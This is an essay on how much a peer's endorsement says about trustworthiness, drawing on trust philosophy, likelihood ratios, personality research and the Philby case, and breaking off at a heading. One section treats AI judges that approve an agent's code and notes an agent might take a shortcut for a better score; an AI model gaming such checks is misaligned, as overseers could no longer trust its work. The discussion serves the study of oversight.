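# Peer endorsement as evidence of trustworthiness in people and AI systems

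## Trustworthiness, endorsement and what one endorsement is worth

Peer endorsement is a statement or act by which a colleague, or a comparable AI system, vouches for an agent. People rely on it when they have to judge someone whose conduct they cannot observe. Employers ask for references, patients ask one doctor about another, and voters listen to a candidate's former aides. Endorsers work with the person they vouch for, so they have usually seen things the listener has not. But they probably also like that person and may depend on them, which can bias their testimony.

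The directors of a company hear that their chief executive has misled them. While they deliberate, most of her staff sign a letter saying that they have worked with her for years, that they would trust her with anything, and that the board should keep her. The staff see her every week, while the directors meet her a few times a year. How much weight should the board give the letter?

In the other case, a software company has an AI model write changes to its programs. The engineers cannot read all of them, so a second AI model reads each change and either sends it back or approves it for release to customers. Personal loyalty plays little part here, but the company still trusts work it has not inspected on the word of the worker's close peer, much as the board would if it took the staff at their word.

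Whether it makes sense to rely on an endorsement depends on what "trustworthy" means and on how much more likely a trustworthy agent is to receive it than an untrustworthy one.

### Trusting someone to do something

Most philosophers of trust think it leaves out too much to call someone trustworthy without saying who trusts them and with what. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), analysed trust as a three-part relation: "A trusts B with valued thing C". The political theorist Russell Hardin used a close variant, A trusts B to do X. Cook illustrates it in *Trust in Society* with an acquaintance you might trust to manage your money, handle your mail and feed your cat while you are away, but not trust with your car or your child.

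Trustworthiness is the matching quality in B, a disposition to do what particular people rely on B to do in particular matters, even when doing so leaves B worse off. Cook calls the failure to separate trust from trustworthiness perhaps the most common flaw in the literature. The distinction matters a good deal for endorsements because the staff's trust in their chief executive is a fact about the staff, while the board wants to know whether she is trustworthy.

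Some philosophers deny that three-place trust, in which one person trusts another to do something, is more basic than simply trusting a person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out two of their arguments. Paul Faulkner points to infants, who trust their mothers without any task in mind. Domenicucci and Holton compare trust with love, since hardly anyone would explain Antony's love for Cleopatra as love for particular things about her. Katherine Hawley instead explains trusting a person outright as relying on them to fulfil whatever commitments they have. The dispute makes little difference to anyone weighing an endorsement, because an outsider always relies on a person for something. "She has never once misstated a budget" is therefore more useful to the board than "We would trust her with anything", even though the second sounds stronger.

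### What lies behind the disposition

According to Baier, when A trusts B, A counts on B's goodwill. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, but they relied on him without trusting him. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Trusting someone also means giving them discretion, because a person who looks after something for someone else needs room to decide how. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has exceeded her discretion, even if she meant well. Discretion also lets a surgeon or a plumber pass off carelessness, or something worse, as an honest judgement call, so the person who trusts them is open to harm that they have not yet noticed. This is one reason to ask a colleague, who is closer to where those decisions are made.

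Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, bases trust on interest, where Baier bases it on goodwill. When A and B keep doing things for each other, both have a reason to want the arrangement to last. If B values the relationship enough, B counts A's interests as part of B's own, which gives A grounds to trust B. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest. Nobody can have such relationships with vast numbers of people. In a footnote, Hardin considers a case in which you trust someone and I distrust him. If trustworthiness is a matter of character or moral commitment, one of us is mistaken. If it is a matter of encapsulated interest, we may both be right, because he has reason to look after you but not me. The staff and a sceptical director could both be right in the same way.

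Hawley (2019), in *How to be trustworthy*, argues that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. In one of her examples, a person regularly brings too much lunch to work and lets a colleague eat the leftovers. If she packs less one day, she hasn't betrayed the colleague, because she never committed to feeding anyone. The colleague would have a complaint if the two had planned to eat together. In her chapter *Trustworthiness*, Hawley allows that people can be trustworthy whatever their reasons for keeping their commitments. They do need competence, however. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes the "terribly nice person" who cannot refuse a request, takes on too much and misses the deadline, and the overconfident person who misjudges his own skills. Both are untrustworthy even though they aren't dishonest. A colleague who vouches for such a person's good intentions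 may be right about them and still mislead someone who needs the work done on time.

Management researchers have tended to list the qualities that make someone trustworthy, and Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, reduced these lists to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is specific to a domain, so a fine analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, aside from any profit motive, as a mentor might for a protégé. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable, so someone committed to profit at all costs has integrity only for people who approve of that principle. A person can have some of these qualities without the others. Mayer and colleagues imagine an able manager of doubtful integrity who grows attached to one employee and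 finds resources for her at other people's expense. She could praise him honestly, but they question whether even she could avoid wondering when he will betray her too.

The accounts disagree most sharply over motive. A chief executive might be honest with her staff only because she needs them to stay. Baier would say that the staff rely on her but do not, strictly, trust her. Hardin would call this the common case of trustworthiness, and for Hawley the motive would not matter as long as she kept her commitments. In practice, the motive determines when an endorsement goes out of date. If she was honest because she needed her staff, their experience of her is a reliable guide for as long as she needs them, and may be worthless from the day she decides to sell the company.

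These grounds for trust also differ in how far an insider's experience applies to an outsider. A chief executive's goodwill towards her staff may not extend to anyone else, and neither may her interest in keeping them. Her habit of keeping commitments extends to anyone to whom she has made one. Mayer and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that people judge a new acquaintance mainly on integrity, partly because third parties can report on it, whereas evidence of benevolence towards oneself comes from direct dealings. This seems right for the board, since the staff can testify to the chief executive's skill and principles but can say little about her concern for the directors.

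Philosophers disagree about whether trust is a kind of belief, which complicates the meaning of "I trust her". If it is, a sincere declaration of trust reports what the speaker expects, and the speaker may have evidence for it. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases that fit this view badly. A friend may go on trusting despite evidence of guilt. An adult may give a teenager an important job without expecting success, hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more reliable. Alfano notes in *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* that trust can work as a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way. Trust also seems hard to combine with checking. If A asks B to drive the car straight home and then secretly follows B all the way, A does not seem to trust B any more. It would follow that the colleague who trusts most completely may be one who has checked least, so an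 outsider does better to ask what the colleague has seen than how strongly the colleague feels.

### The faithful cartel

Baier observed that conspiracy, as much as fellowship, thrives where people trust each other. In a hypothetical cartel, six cement producers secretly agree to keep prices high instead of competing. Each has accepted a quota and could make a quick profit by selling a little more at a discount, but in twenty years none has done so or talked to the authorities. When one firm's kiln broke down, the others filled its orders and handed the customers back afterwards. Each of the six directors would sincerely say of any other that he has never dealt with anyone more reliable.

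A customer can learn from this praise that the director keeps his word to the other members of the cartel, but not whether he will offer her a fair price. If she knew what he had promised them, she would conclude that he will not. His reliability keeps her bill high, so she would be better off if he broke his word to the cartel.

Hardin notes that a shop ordinarily treats its customers well because it needs them to come back. The cartel lacks this reason because its customers have nowhere else to go, so nobody encapsulates their interests. By the standard of Mayer and colleagues, the director has integrity for the members, who accept his principles, but not for the customer, who would not accept them. On Hawley's view, much depends on what he has promised. If he merely quotes a price, he may have exploited the customer without breaking any commitment to her. But he breaks a commitment each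 time he signs a tender stating that he set the price independently.

The case is hardest for Baier, although she partly foresaw it. Under her moral test for trust, a relationship is decent if it would survive each party's knowing what the other relies on. Trust that rests on fear or successful concealment fails because that knowledge would destroy it. The six directors could pass, since each relies on the others' wish for high prices and everyone knows it. But Baier asked in the same essay what a trust-tied community without justice could be "but a group of mutual blackmailers and exploiters", and she conceded that her test judges two-party relationships one at a time and ignores the network around them, which here includes the customer.

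The praise would be more useful to the customer if the way a director treats fellow members were a guide to how he treats customers. That might be true if he habitually kept his promises to everyone and had made promises to customers too, or if members and customers wanted the same thing from him. People make a similar assumption whenever they use a workmate's reference to judge how someone will treat the public, and it is often reasonable. It fails in the cartel because the director can keep faith with one group only by deceiving the other. The board should therefore look at what the staff are praising. If they admire the chief executive for keeping the board away from their projects, the board is in the same position as the cartel's customers.

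### The likelihood ratio

An endorsement can be weak evidence even when it is about the right matter. Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta, whose chapter Cook summarises, call "can I trust this person to do X?" the primary problem of trust. The secondary problem is whether one can trust the signs of trustworthiness, since untrustworthy people have good reason to mimic them. A sign is useful to the extent that trustworthy people show it more often than untrustworthy people do.

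The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the number of times likelier the evidence is if the agent is trustworthy than if it is not. To apply it, one states one's opinion as odds (a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is 4 to 1) and multiplies:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before hearing from anyone a board thinks it 50% likely that its chief executive is trustworthy in her reports to them. A colleague of hers would praise a trustworthy leader with probability 0.9. Because he is generous and under pressure, he would praise an untrustworthy one with probability 0.6. If he praises her, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the odds that she is trustworthy rise from 1:1 to 1.5:1, and the probability rises to 60%.

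Of 200 such leaders, 100 trustworthy and 100 not, the colleague would praise 90 of the trustworthy ones and 60 of the others. So 90 of the 150 leaders he praises, or 60%, would be trustworthy.

Now suppose the board asks him and he declines to praise her. He would do so with probability 0.1 if she were trustworthy and 0.4 if she were not, a ratio of 1/4, so the board's 50% falls to 20%. His refusal changes the odds by a factor of four, compared with one and a half for his praise. When praise is the norm, a refusal is stronger evidence than praise. This applies only if the board asked him, since silence from a colleague whom nobody approached may be worth nothing as evidence. A published letter shows who signed, but it doesn't distinguish people who declined from those who were away.

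A colleague who is harder to please might praise a trustworthy leader with probability 0.8 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.2. Her praise has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the board's probability that the leader is trustworthy from 50% to 80%.

| Colleague | Response | Probability if leader is trustworthy | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Board's 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
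| Generous | Praises | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Generous | Declines | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1/4 | 20% |
| Harder to please | Praises | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
| Harder to please | Declines | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 20% |

She praises good leaders slightly less often than he does, but her praise is much stronger evidence because she so seldom praises bad ones. The generous colleague could not make his praise much more informative by praising good leaders more often. Even if he praised every trustworthy leader, the ratio would be only 1 divided by 0.6, about 1.67, and the board could be no more than 62.5% confident that a leader he praised was trustworthy.

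The ratio adjusts the board's existing opinion, so the result depends on where the board started. A board that began at 10%, perhaps because it had already seen some awkward documents, would end at about 14% after the generous colleague's praise and at about 31% after the stricter one's. A second colleague's praise does not automatically multiply the odds again, because the two colleagues may be passing on the same impression.

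The likelihood ratio of an endorsement depends on the question it is used to answer. In the cartel, a member's praise for a director may have a high ratio as evidence that he keeps faith with members. The same praise may have a ratio of 1 as evidence that he is fair to customers, if members praise everyone who keeps to the quota and everyone does. It should then leave a customer's opinion unchanged. The ratio can also fall below 1. Suppose that a director who was open with customers about the price-fixing would keep the members' good opinion with probability 0.1, and one who deceived customers would keep it with probability 0.9. The members' praise then has a ratio of 1/9 as evidence of openness, and a customer who thought there was a 50% chance that the director was open should lower that to 10%. Praise can therefore be evidence against the person who receives it, even when it is sincere,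 unanimous and well informed.

Nobody can look up the numbers for a real colleague, but a board might know that one manager writes glowing references for everybody, or that another once refused to write one for a friend, and can roughly estimate the ratio from that. A rough estimate is often enough, because the main question is a simple one, whether the person would have said the same if the leader were not trustworthy.

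### AI agents, AI judges and AI oversight

An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, computer code or other output. It becomes an AI agent when it takes actions to complete a task, alone or with others. For example, an agent fixing a faulty program might open files, make a change, run a test, read the error message and try again, without a person choosing the steps.

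An AI judge is an AI model that people use to grade or approve a model's output or conduct. It receives the work, usually with the original request and some criteria, and returns a score, a choice between two answers, or a yes or no. The second model at the software company is an AI judge.

AI oversight means checking what AI systems do and correcting or stopping them when they go wrong. People do part of this, but agents produce more than people can read, so developers hand much of the checking to other AI models. Some of these models grade finished work, and others monitor an agent as it acts and flag problems.

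Philosophers have written about trust in institutions and robots, but most would agree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that such talk is coherent only if these forms of trust have something in common with trust between people. If trustworthiness requires goodwill, it is hard to call a program trustworthy, because it may have none. Karen Jones, who holds a goodwill account, allows that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", and says that we can only rely on mere machinery. Treating trustworthiness as a disposition requires less, since we can ask whether a coding agent does what its users rely on it to do, even when a shortcut would earn it a better score, without deciding whether it wishes them well.

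The same arithmetic applies to an AI judge. If it approves sound changes with probability 0.9 and faulty ones with probability 0.6, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as the generous colleague's. Unlike the board, the company can plant known faults in a thousand changes and count how many the judge approves, though the count applies to faults like the ones it planted.

### Four questions to put to an endorsement

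How much an endorsement is worth, from a person or from an AI model, comes down to four questions.

1. Scope: what exactly does the endorser vouch for, and towards whom? The answer fixes the question to which the likelihood ratio belongs. The cartel's customer goes wrong here if she hears "reliable" and supplies "to me".
2. Access: how much of the relevant conduct has the endorser been able to observe? An endorser who could not have seen the bad behaviour would give the same praise whether or not it took place.
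3. Independence: if there are several endorsers, does each add something? They are conditionally independent if, once one knows whether the agent is trustworthy, hearing one verdict gives no further clue to another. Only then can one multiply their ratios together.
4. Stake: what does the endorser gain or lose by vouching? Someone who will suffer if the agent proves untrustworthy has a stake in being right. Someone who profits when others think the agent trustworthy, whether or not it is, has a stake in being believed, and will tend to praise the untrustworthy more often. Many endorsers, the chief executive's staff among them, have both.

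## What close colleagues can and cannot see

The staff's word about whether their chief executive is punctual deserves more weight than the directors', because the staff have seen more of her and so can judge her more accurately. The same argument is much shakier when applied to whether she misleads the board, because the staff may never see what she tells the directors, may not recognise a misleading report if they do see one, and may be too fond of her to conclude that she is misleading anyone.

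### From conduct to judgement

In 1995 the psychologist David Funder set out what has to happen before one person can judge another's personality accurately. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, used his scheme, the realistic accuracy model, to organise a large review of the research. It has four steps:

- Relevance: the person must be in a situation that lets the trait show. An honest chief executive and a dishonest one may write identical reports in a year when all the news is good.
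- Availability: the behaviour must happen where the observer can perceive it. If she misleads the directors in a private meeting, her staff have nothing to go on.
- Detection: the observer must notice it. A colleague may read the report and miss the figure that she left out.
- Utilisation: the observer must put what they noticed together correctly. A colleague who spots the omission may put it down to haste.

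A judgement can be accurate only if all four steps succeed. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had (an invented figure), all four would succeed only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Working beside someone for years mainly helps with availability, and only for their conduct at work.

### What more contact adds

Connelly and Ones pooled studies of more than 44,000 people in 263 samples. They tested whether two observers agreed about a person, whether observers agreed with the person's self-description, and whether observers' ratings predicted behaviour such as performance at work.

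The results are correlations, where 0 means that two sets of ratings are unrelated and 1 means that they match perfectly. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, gives a way to interpret the values in between. If half the people in a group are high on a trait and half are low, a judge whose ratings correlate at 0.30 with the truth puts about 65 in every 100 in the correct half, compared with 50 by guessing. Even slight contact can produce correlations this high. In an early study, undergraduates sat together for 15 minutes without talking, and their ratings of one another correlated above 0.30 on extraversion, conscientiousness and openness to experience.

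The table gives Connelly and Ones's estimates of how well one observer's rating matches a person's self-rating, corrected for how ratings change between occasions.

| Observer | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Friends | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| People who live together | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
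| Work colleagues | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Strangers | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Colleagues spend most of the working week together, yet they judged every trait here except agreeableness little better than strangers did. Connelly and Ones conclude that intimacy matters more than frequency of contact, since people tell friends about worries and doubts that they keep from colleagues. Length of acquaintance doesn't guarantee accuracy. Parents have usually known a person longer than anyone else, but their ratings of conscientiousness matched self-ratings less well than spouses' ratings did (0.49 against 0.62).

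Intimacy in this sense need not involve affection. One study in the review followed students who began sharing a room as strangers. After two weeks they judged each other about as well as colleagues do on most traits, and after 15 weeks about as well as friends or relatives do. How well they got on did not affect their accuracy. They seem to have learned from seeing each other in private. Most of a chief executive's staff never see her in private, but someone who travels with her, or sits with her while she prepares for board meetings, may know things that the other signatories of the letter do not.

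Self-ratings are an odd standard of accuracy, though, because people can be wrong about themselves. Colleagues' ratings look considerably better when tested against behaviour. Across seven samples with 1,190 people in all, an observer's rating of someone's conscientiousness, usually a colleague's, correlated at 0.29 with job performance as judged by somebody else, compared with 0.20 for self-ratings. Observers' ratings also outperformed self-ratings, by varying margins, for emotional stability, openness and agreeableness. So an employer who wants to know whether a candidate will get the work done has good reason to ask people who have worked with her. Whether they can judge her honesty equally well is a harder question.

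### Why honesty is hard to judge

Intimacy helped least with agreeableness, roughly how kind and cooperative someone is. Agreement about it was 0.43 between two friends of the same person, 0.33 between two strangers, and only 0.31 between two relatives. On emotional stability, by contrast, relatives agreed at 0.44 and strangers at 0.27. Connelly and Ones say that intimacy improves accuracy only minimally for traits like agreeableness, on which people judge one another strongly. Their claim fits the agreement between observers better than it fits the table above, where friends' and relatives' ratings of agreeableness still matched self-ratings much more closely than strangers' ratings did.

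Funder had expected observers to do badly on such traits because people hide their worst behaviour. Connelly and Ones found a different reason in the case of agreeableness. Friends and relatives do see the signs of it, but each interprets them in light of how much they like the person. Connelly and Ones estimate that if these individual differences could be averaged out, the relatives' combined rating would correlate with the self-rating at 0.91.

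Honesty probably has the same problem, since few traits matter more to whether people approve of someone. It also depends on motives that nobody else can see directly. Concealment is likely to matter here after all, because people can be disagreeable in front of their colleagues for years, but a lie only works if the colleague who hears it doesn't notice.

In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, Helzer, Furr and colleagues asked 173 students and members of the public to rate themselves on 41 statements about moral character, and asked 493 of their friends, relatives and co-workers to rate them on the same statements. Agreement between two informants was 0.24 for a person's overall moral character. It was highest for temperance, such as whether the person overindulges, at 0.35, and lowest for honesty, at 0.09. Agreement was higher for characteristics that show in outward behaviour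 and lower for more socially desirable ones.

Agreement between two observers also sets a rough upper limit on how accurate each can be. If both are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between them is the square of each one's correlation with the truth. A correlation of 0.09 between observers then implies that each correlates at about 0.30 with the truth, which would put 65 people in 100 in the correct half. An informant's report that someone is more honest than average would have a likelihood ratio of 65/35, or about 1.9. The ratio is lower if the informants share some of their errors, perhaps because both have heard the same stories. The estimate is also imprecise, since informants agreed about honesty at 0.17 among the members of the public and not at all among the students.

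Helzer and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from their data. They take agreement among informants as evidence that moral character exists, which some philosophers and psychologists doubt. If the sceptics were right, people who know someone from different parts of life should not agree about that person's character at all. This is a fair reply, but the board needs more than evidence that honesty exists. The informants also rated the people who had nominated them as more honest than those people rated themselves, with averages of 4.18 and 4.01 on a five-point scale.

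Taya Cohen and four colleagues got better results with a broader trait, honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. In *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, they surveyed pairs who knew each other well and found moderately high agreement between self-ratings and the other person's ratings. The trait's breadth may explain some of the difference, because earlier research that Helzer and colleagues cite found much lower agreement about sincerity than about the other three components. Cohen's participants also projected their own level of moral character onto each other. An honest colleague may therefore overrate a dishonest leader because it would not occur to her to do what he does.

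### What co-workers see of misconduct

In *Moral Character in the Workplace*, the same five researchers (Cohen, Panter and colleagues, 2014) then asked about 1,500 American employees in two studies to record each week for three months how often they did things like being rude to customers, taking supplies home or leaving early. The researchers used questionnaires completed at the start to sort the employees into groups with low, average and high moral character. Each employee could also name a co-worker, and 341 of these co-workers reported what they had seen over the past month. They said they knew the employee well, averaging 4.19 on a five-point scale.

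Employees in the low group admitted to more misconduct in the first week than their co-workers had observed in a month. The gap did not appear for helpful acts such as coaching a colleague, presumably because people are happy for others to see those. Colleagues are therefore likely to see most of a person's good conduct but miss much of the bad.

Co-workers reported more misconduct for the low group than for the average group, though in one of the two studies the difference could have been due to chance. But they reported so little for everyone else that their answers did not separate average employees from the most scrupulous. Cohen and colleagues used these reports to measure misconduct, not to predict it. Their results show how much colleagues miss, but not how often the people whom colleagues call honest go on to cheat, which a board would also want to know.

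### Liking, knowing and chosen referees

Even a colleague who has seen the relevant conduct may give a verdict that mostly expresses affection. In *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025) separate the real characteristics that a judgement reflects from the judge's attitude to the person. People who like someone tend to call her more joyful and less jealous than people who don't, whatever she is like. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Because of it, a letter praising a leader as honest, brilliant, brave and kind may be evidence only that the writer likes her.

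Daniel Leising and two co-authors had earlier tried to separate liking someone from knowing them. In a sample of 403, informants who liked a person more described that person more favourably, and their descriptions of the people they liked were similar to one another. Such descriptions are therefore less useful for telling people apart.

In a second study, the researchers asked 90 people to name someone they did not like, and the people named then chose their own informants. These informants liked them very much, described them in glowing terms, and mostly said what an average person would say about himself or herself. There was some evidence that informants who liked a person less were more accurate. Informants who felt they knew a person better were more willing to say something negative, but they did not agree with one another more. So even people whom someone else disliked could easily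 get warm references. The researchers advised recruiters to choose referees without regard to the candidate's wishes.

This seems to conflict with the study by Helzer and colleagues, who found that agreement hardly changed when they accounted for how much each informant liked the person. But participants had nominated their own informants, so few of the informants were hostile or indifferent. The study also tested whether informants ranked people in the same order. If liking made every informant equally generous, all the ratings would rise but the order would stay the same.

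Employers have run into the same problem with references. Letters of recommendation predict performance in a new job poorly, partly because nearly every applicant can find someone to say something nice. Reports that ask every referee the same specific questions predict it consistently better, apparently because they leave less room for leniency. How the referee knew the person also seems to matter. Connelly and Ones found that ratings of students' extraversion predicted academic achievement best when they came from school principals, referees and interviewers, and much less well when they came from friends and classmates. They suspect that the adults' ratings partly reflected diligence. A board that wanted better evidence than the staff's letter could choose its own witnesses, including people who had left the company, and ask each the same questions about particular reports and decisions.

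### Should a friend believe the best?

Some philosophers think a good friend ought to be biased in this way. Simon Keller imagines Eric, whose friend Rebecca is about to read her poems at a café where the poetry is usually bad. A stranger would expect her poems to be bad too, but Keller thinks Eric, as a good friend, should go in disposed to think well of them. Sarah Stroud makes a similar argument about character. When a good friend hears that you have behaved badly, she looks harder for holes in the story, thinks of more innocent explanations, and is slower to conclude that you are a bad person. Both accept that this can conflict with the ordinary duty to believe what the evidence supports.

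One reply is that a friend often has better evidence than a stranger, so she can doubt an accusation while following the same standards of evidence as anyone else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an accusation is four times as likely if a person is untrustworthy as if she is trustworthy. A director who was 50% confident that she is trustworthy should drop to 20%. A friend whose long experience justified 95% confidence should drop only to about 83%. The friend seems stubborn to the director, although both gave the accusation the same weight.

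Another reply is that loyalty concerns what people do more than what they believe. A friend can find you a lawyer, sit with you at the hearing and refuse to gossip while privately fearing that you are guilty. Both replies have force, but neither fully answers Stroud's point, because people do seem to search harder for innocent explanations for a friend, and prior evidence alone would not explain the extra effort. Whether or not friends should do this, if they do, they will sincerely praise some people who don't deserve it, so their praise is weaker evidence even when they have no money at stake.

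### Kim Philby's friends

Kim Philby became a Soviet agent in 1934 and later joined MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. By the end of the Second World War he was running its work against Soviet espionage. In 1951 Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, two other British officials spying for Moscow, fled to the Soviet Union. Burgess had been living in Philby's house in Washington. Officers at MI5, the domestic security service, and at the CIA concluded that Philby was probably a spy too. MI6 let him go, but friends there, above all Nicholas Elliott, insisted that he was innocent. In 1955 the foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that he had no reason to conclude that Philby had betrayed his country, and Philby was soon working for MI6 again in Beirut.

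Elliott had known Philby for over a decade, had worked and drunk with him, and knew his family. By the usual standards of closeness, he was an excellent witness. But Philby met his Soviet contacts in secret, so Elliott could observe almost none of the conduct in question. In Funder's terms, the judgment process failed at availability.

Some clues did reach Philby's colleagues. In 1945 a Soviet official in Istanbul offered to identify Soviet agents inside British intelligence. Philby got himself put in charge of the case and delayed, and the Soviets removed the man before Philby arrived. His colleagues saw the delay and put it down to bad luck. The MI5 investigators, who knew Philby less well, had less reason to look for an innocent explanation of the whole pattern.

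Flora Solomon, an old friend of Philby's from outside the service, supplied the missing evidence in 1962. He had tried to recruit her in the 1930s, and she kept quiet for more than two decades, until his newspaper articles about Israel angered her. She had probably seen much less of him than Elliott had, but she had seen him recruiting, and she no longer liked him. Elliott flew to Beirut in January 1963 to confront his friend and obtained a partial confession. Philby escaped to Moscow within days.

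Philby's friends would have defended him just as warmly, for the same reasons and with the same memories, if he had been loyal. Their support therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 on the question of whether he was a Soviet agent, which means it was almost no evidence either way. The case does not prove that outsiders are better judges, because it is famous for the friends' mistake, and investigators suspect innocent people too.

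### Ordinary times and rare temptations

A leader may also have nothing to hide yet. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* describes situationists as arguing that most people have no traits that stay consistent across situations. Much of this debate goes back to the 1920s, when Hartshorne and May tested children's honesty in different settings and found that those who cheated on a test were only modestly more likely to cheat at a game. The agreement that Helzer and colleagues found counts against the strongest version of situationism. But their informants had mostly watched people in everyday life, where a person can be reliably honest without having faced a temptation large enough to test her.

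Suppose that an untrustworthy chief executive would lie to her board only when the truth might cost her the job. Let *q* be the chance that such an occasion arises in a given year, and *d* the chance that a particular colleague would find out about the lie. A trustworthy executive would never lie. If the colleague has worked with her for *n* years and noticed nothing, the likelihood ratio in her favour is

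1 / (1 − *qd*)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.5, both invented values, three clean years give a ratio of about 1.17, which raises a board's estimate from 50% to 54%. Twenty clean years give a ratio of 2.8 and raise the estimate to 74%. If she hides her lies as well as Philby did, *d* is zero and the ratio stays at 1 however long they work together.

One difficult episode can be stronger evidence than all of those quiet years. Suppose a colleague saw the chief executive tell the directors about a failure that she could have hidden and that nearly got her fired. If a trustworthy leader would do that with probability 0.9 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 9, and the board's probability that she is trustworthy rises from 50% to 90%.

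## When many endorsements count as few

Most of the chief executive's staff signed the letter. Their signatures might give the directors the equivalent of two or three pieces of evidence in her favour, though the directors may feel that they have hundreds.

Suppose that five colleagues praise her, each as generous as the one whose praise had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6). If the five are conditionally independent, the board can multiply their ratios to get about 7.6, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%. Suppose instead that only one colleague formed an opinion and the other four repeat whatever that colleague says. The board hears the same five statements, but the combined ratio is still 1.5, so the board should raise its probability only to 60%. The probabilities in this and the later worked examples are invented.

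### What a second believer adds

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) worked out when a second opinion adds anything to the first. He asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count the other experts on each side. Two cases suggest that counting them may not help. A guru's disciples believe whatever the guru believes, however many of them there are. A rumour doesn't become more credible when someone hears it from several people who all picked up the same story.

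Write X for the event that one expert believes a claim H, and Y for the event that another expert believes it. P(X | H) is the probability that the first expert believes H if H is true. The likelihood ratio for one believer is then

P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

and the ratio for two believers is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H)

The probability that both believe H is the probability that the first does, multiplied by the probability that the second does given that the first does. The ratio for two believers can therefore be split into two parts:

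[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The left-hand bracket is the ratio for one believer, so the right-hand bracket is what the second believer adds. A disciple believes H whenever the guru does, whether or not H is true, so both probabilities in that bracket are 1 and the disciple adds nothing. Someone who adopts the first expert's view only 80% or 40% of the time also adds nothing if the percentage is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Disciples are exactly as reliable as the guru because they believe the same things, so reliability alone is not enough reason to count them separately.

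The second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. For example, a manager might back a colleague's praise with probability 0.9 if the leader deserves it and 0.7 if she doesn't. His agreement then raises the ratio from 1.5 to about 1.9, a factor of 9/7. Goldman describes two ways the second expert can meet this condition. He may have his own evidence, as a separate eyewitness does. Or he may listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections she had not considered, and agree only after answering them.

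An outsider rarely knows which of these things happened. The philosopher John Pollock suggested treating experts as independent unless there is a reason not to, but Goldman replies that people who work in the same field very often got their opinions from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. His reply seems even stronger for people in the same company, who attend the same meetings and hear the same stories about the boss.

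### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that wholly dependent opinions can add support. Alves and Posselt explain his example in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know little about the weather but be good judges of meteorologists. If several sensible people who know her record believe her when she predicts a cold day, it is reasonable for a stranger to believe her more. Coady therefore objects that Goldman's argument wrongly holds the probabilities fixed, because learning who trusts an expert can change how much it is rational to trust her.

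Jennifer Lackey made a related argument in 2013. In a case that Alves and Posselt adapt from hers, two food analysts, Catarina and Daniel, test a pizza for gluten and disagree about the result. A third analyst, Abigail, did not do the test but sides with Catarina because the result fits what Abigail knows about such tests and because she knows Catarina's work is good. Lackey would count Abigail's opinion as further support, although it rests entirely on Catarina's. If Abigail simply repeated Catarina's opinion without thinking about it, hers would add nothing, but Lackey would then deny that Abigail was the other analysts' equal, because she would not be forming her beliefs rationally.

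Goldman's own terms can express Coady's point. Suppose a board hears one colleague praise the chief executive and thinks she is equally likely to be careful or careless. Either kind of colleague would praise a trustworthy leader with probability 0.9. A careful colleague would praise an untrustworthy one with probability 0.2, and a careless colleague with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio for the praise is 0.9/0.55, or about 1.6. A second colleague knows nothing about the chief executive but does know the first colleague's record. He repeats her opinion with probability 0.8 if she is careful and 0.2 if she is careless. When he repeats it, the ratio rises to about 2.6, because his agreement makes it more likely that she is careful.

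He therefore discriminates indirectly between true and false praise, and so meets Goldman's condition for adding support. But the support that followers like him can add is limited. A hundred of them could show at most that the first colleague is careful, and a careful colleague's praise has a ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The board would still have only one person's evidence about the chief executive.

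In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett separates the two kinds of evidence with a story about cheating in a logic exam. Once Chad is satisfied that Beth is good at logic, he copies her answer. His favourable opinion of her is a reason to trust her answer, but once you know he has this opinion, it makes no difference whether he copies the answer or misses the exam. An outsider can apply the same test to a signatory by asking whether he is vouching for the leader or for somebody else who vouched for her.

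### Agreement between people who never met

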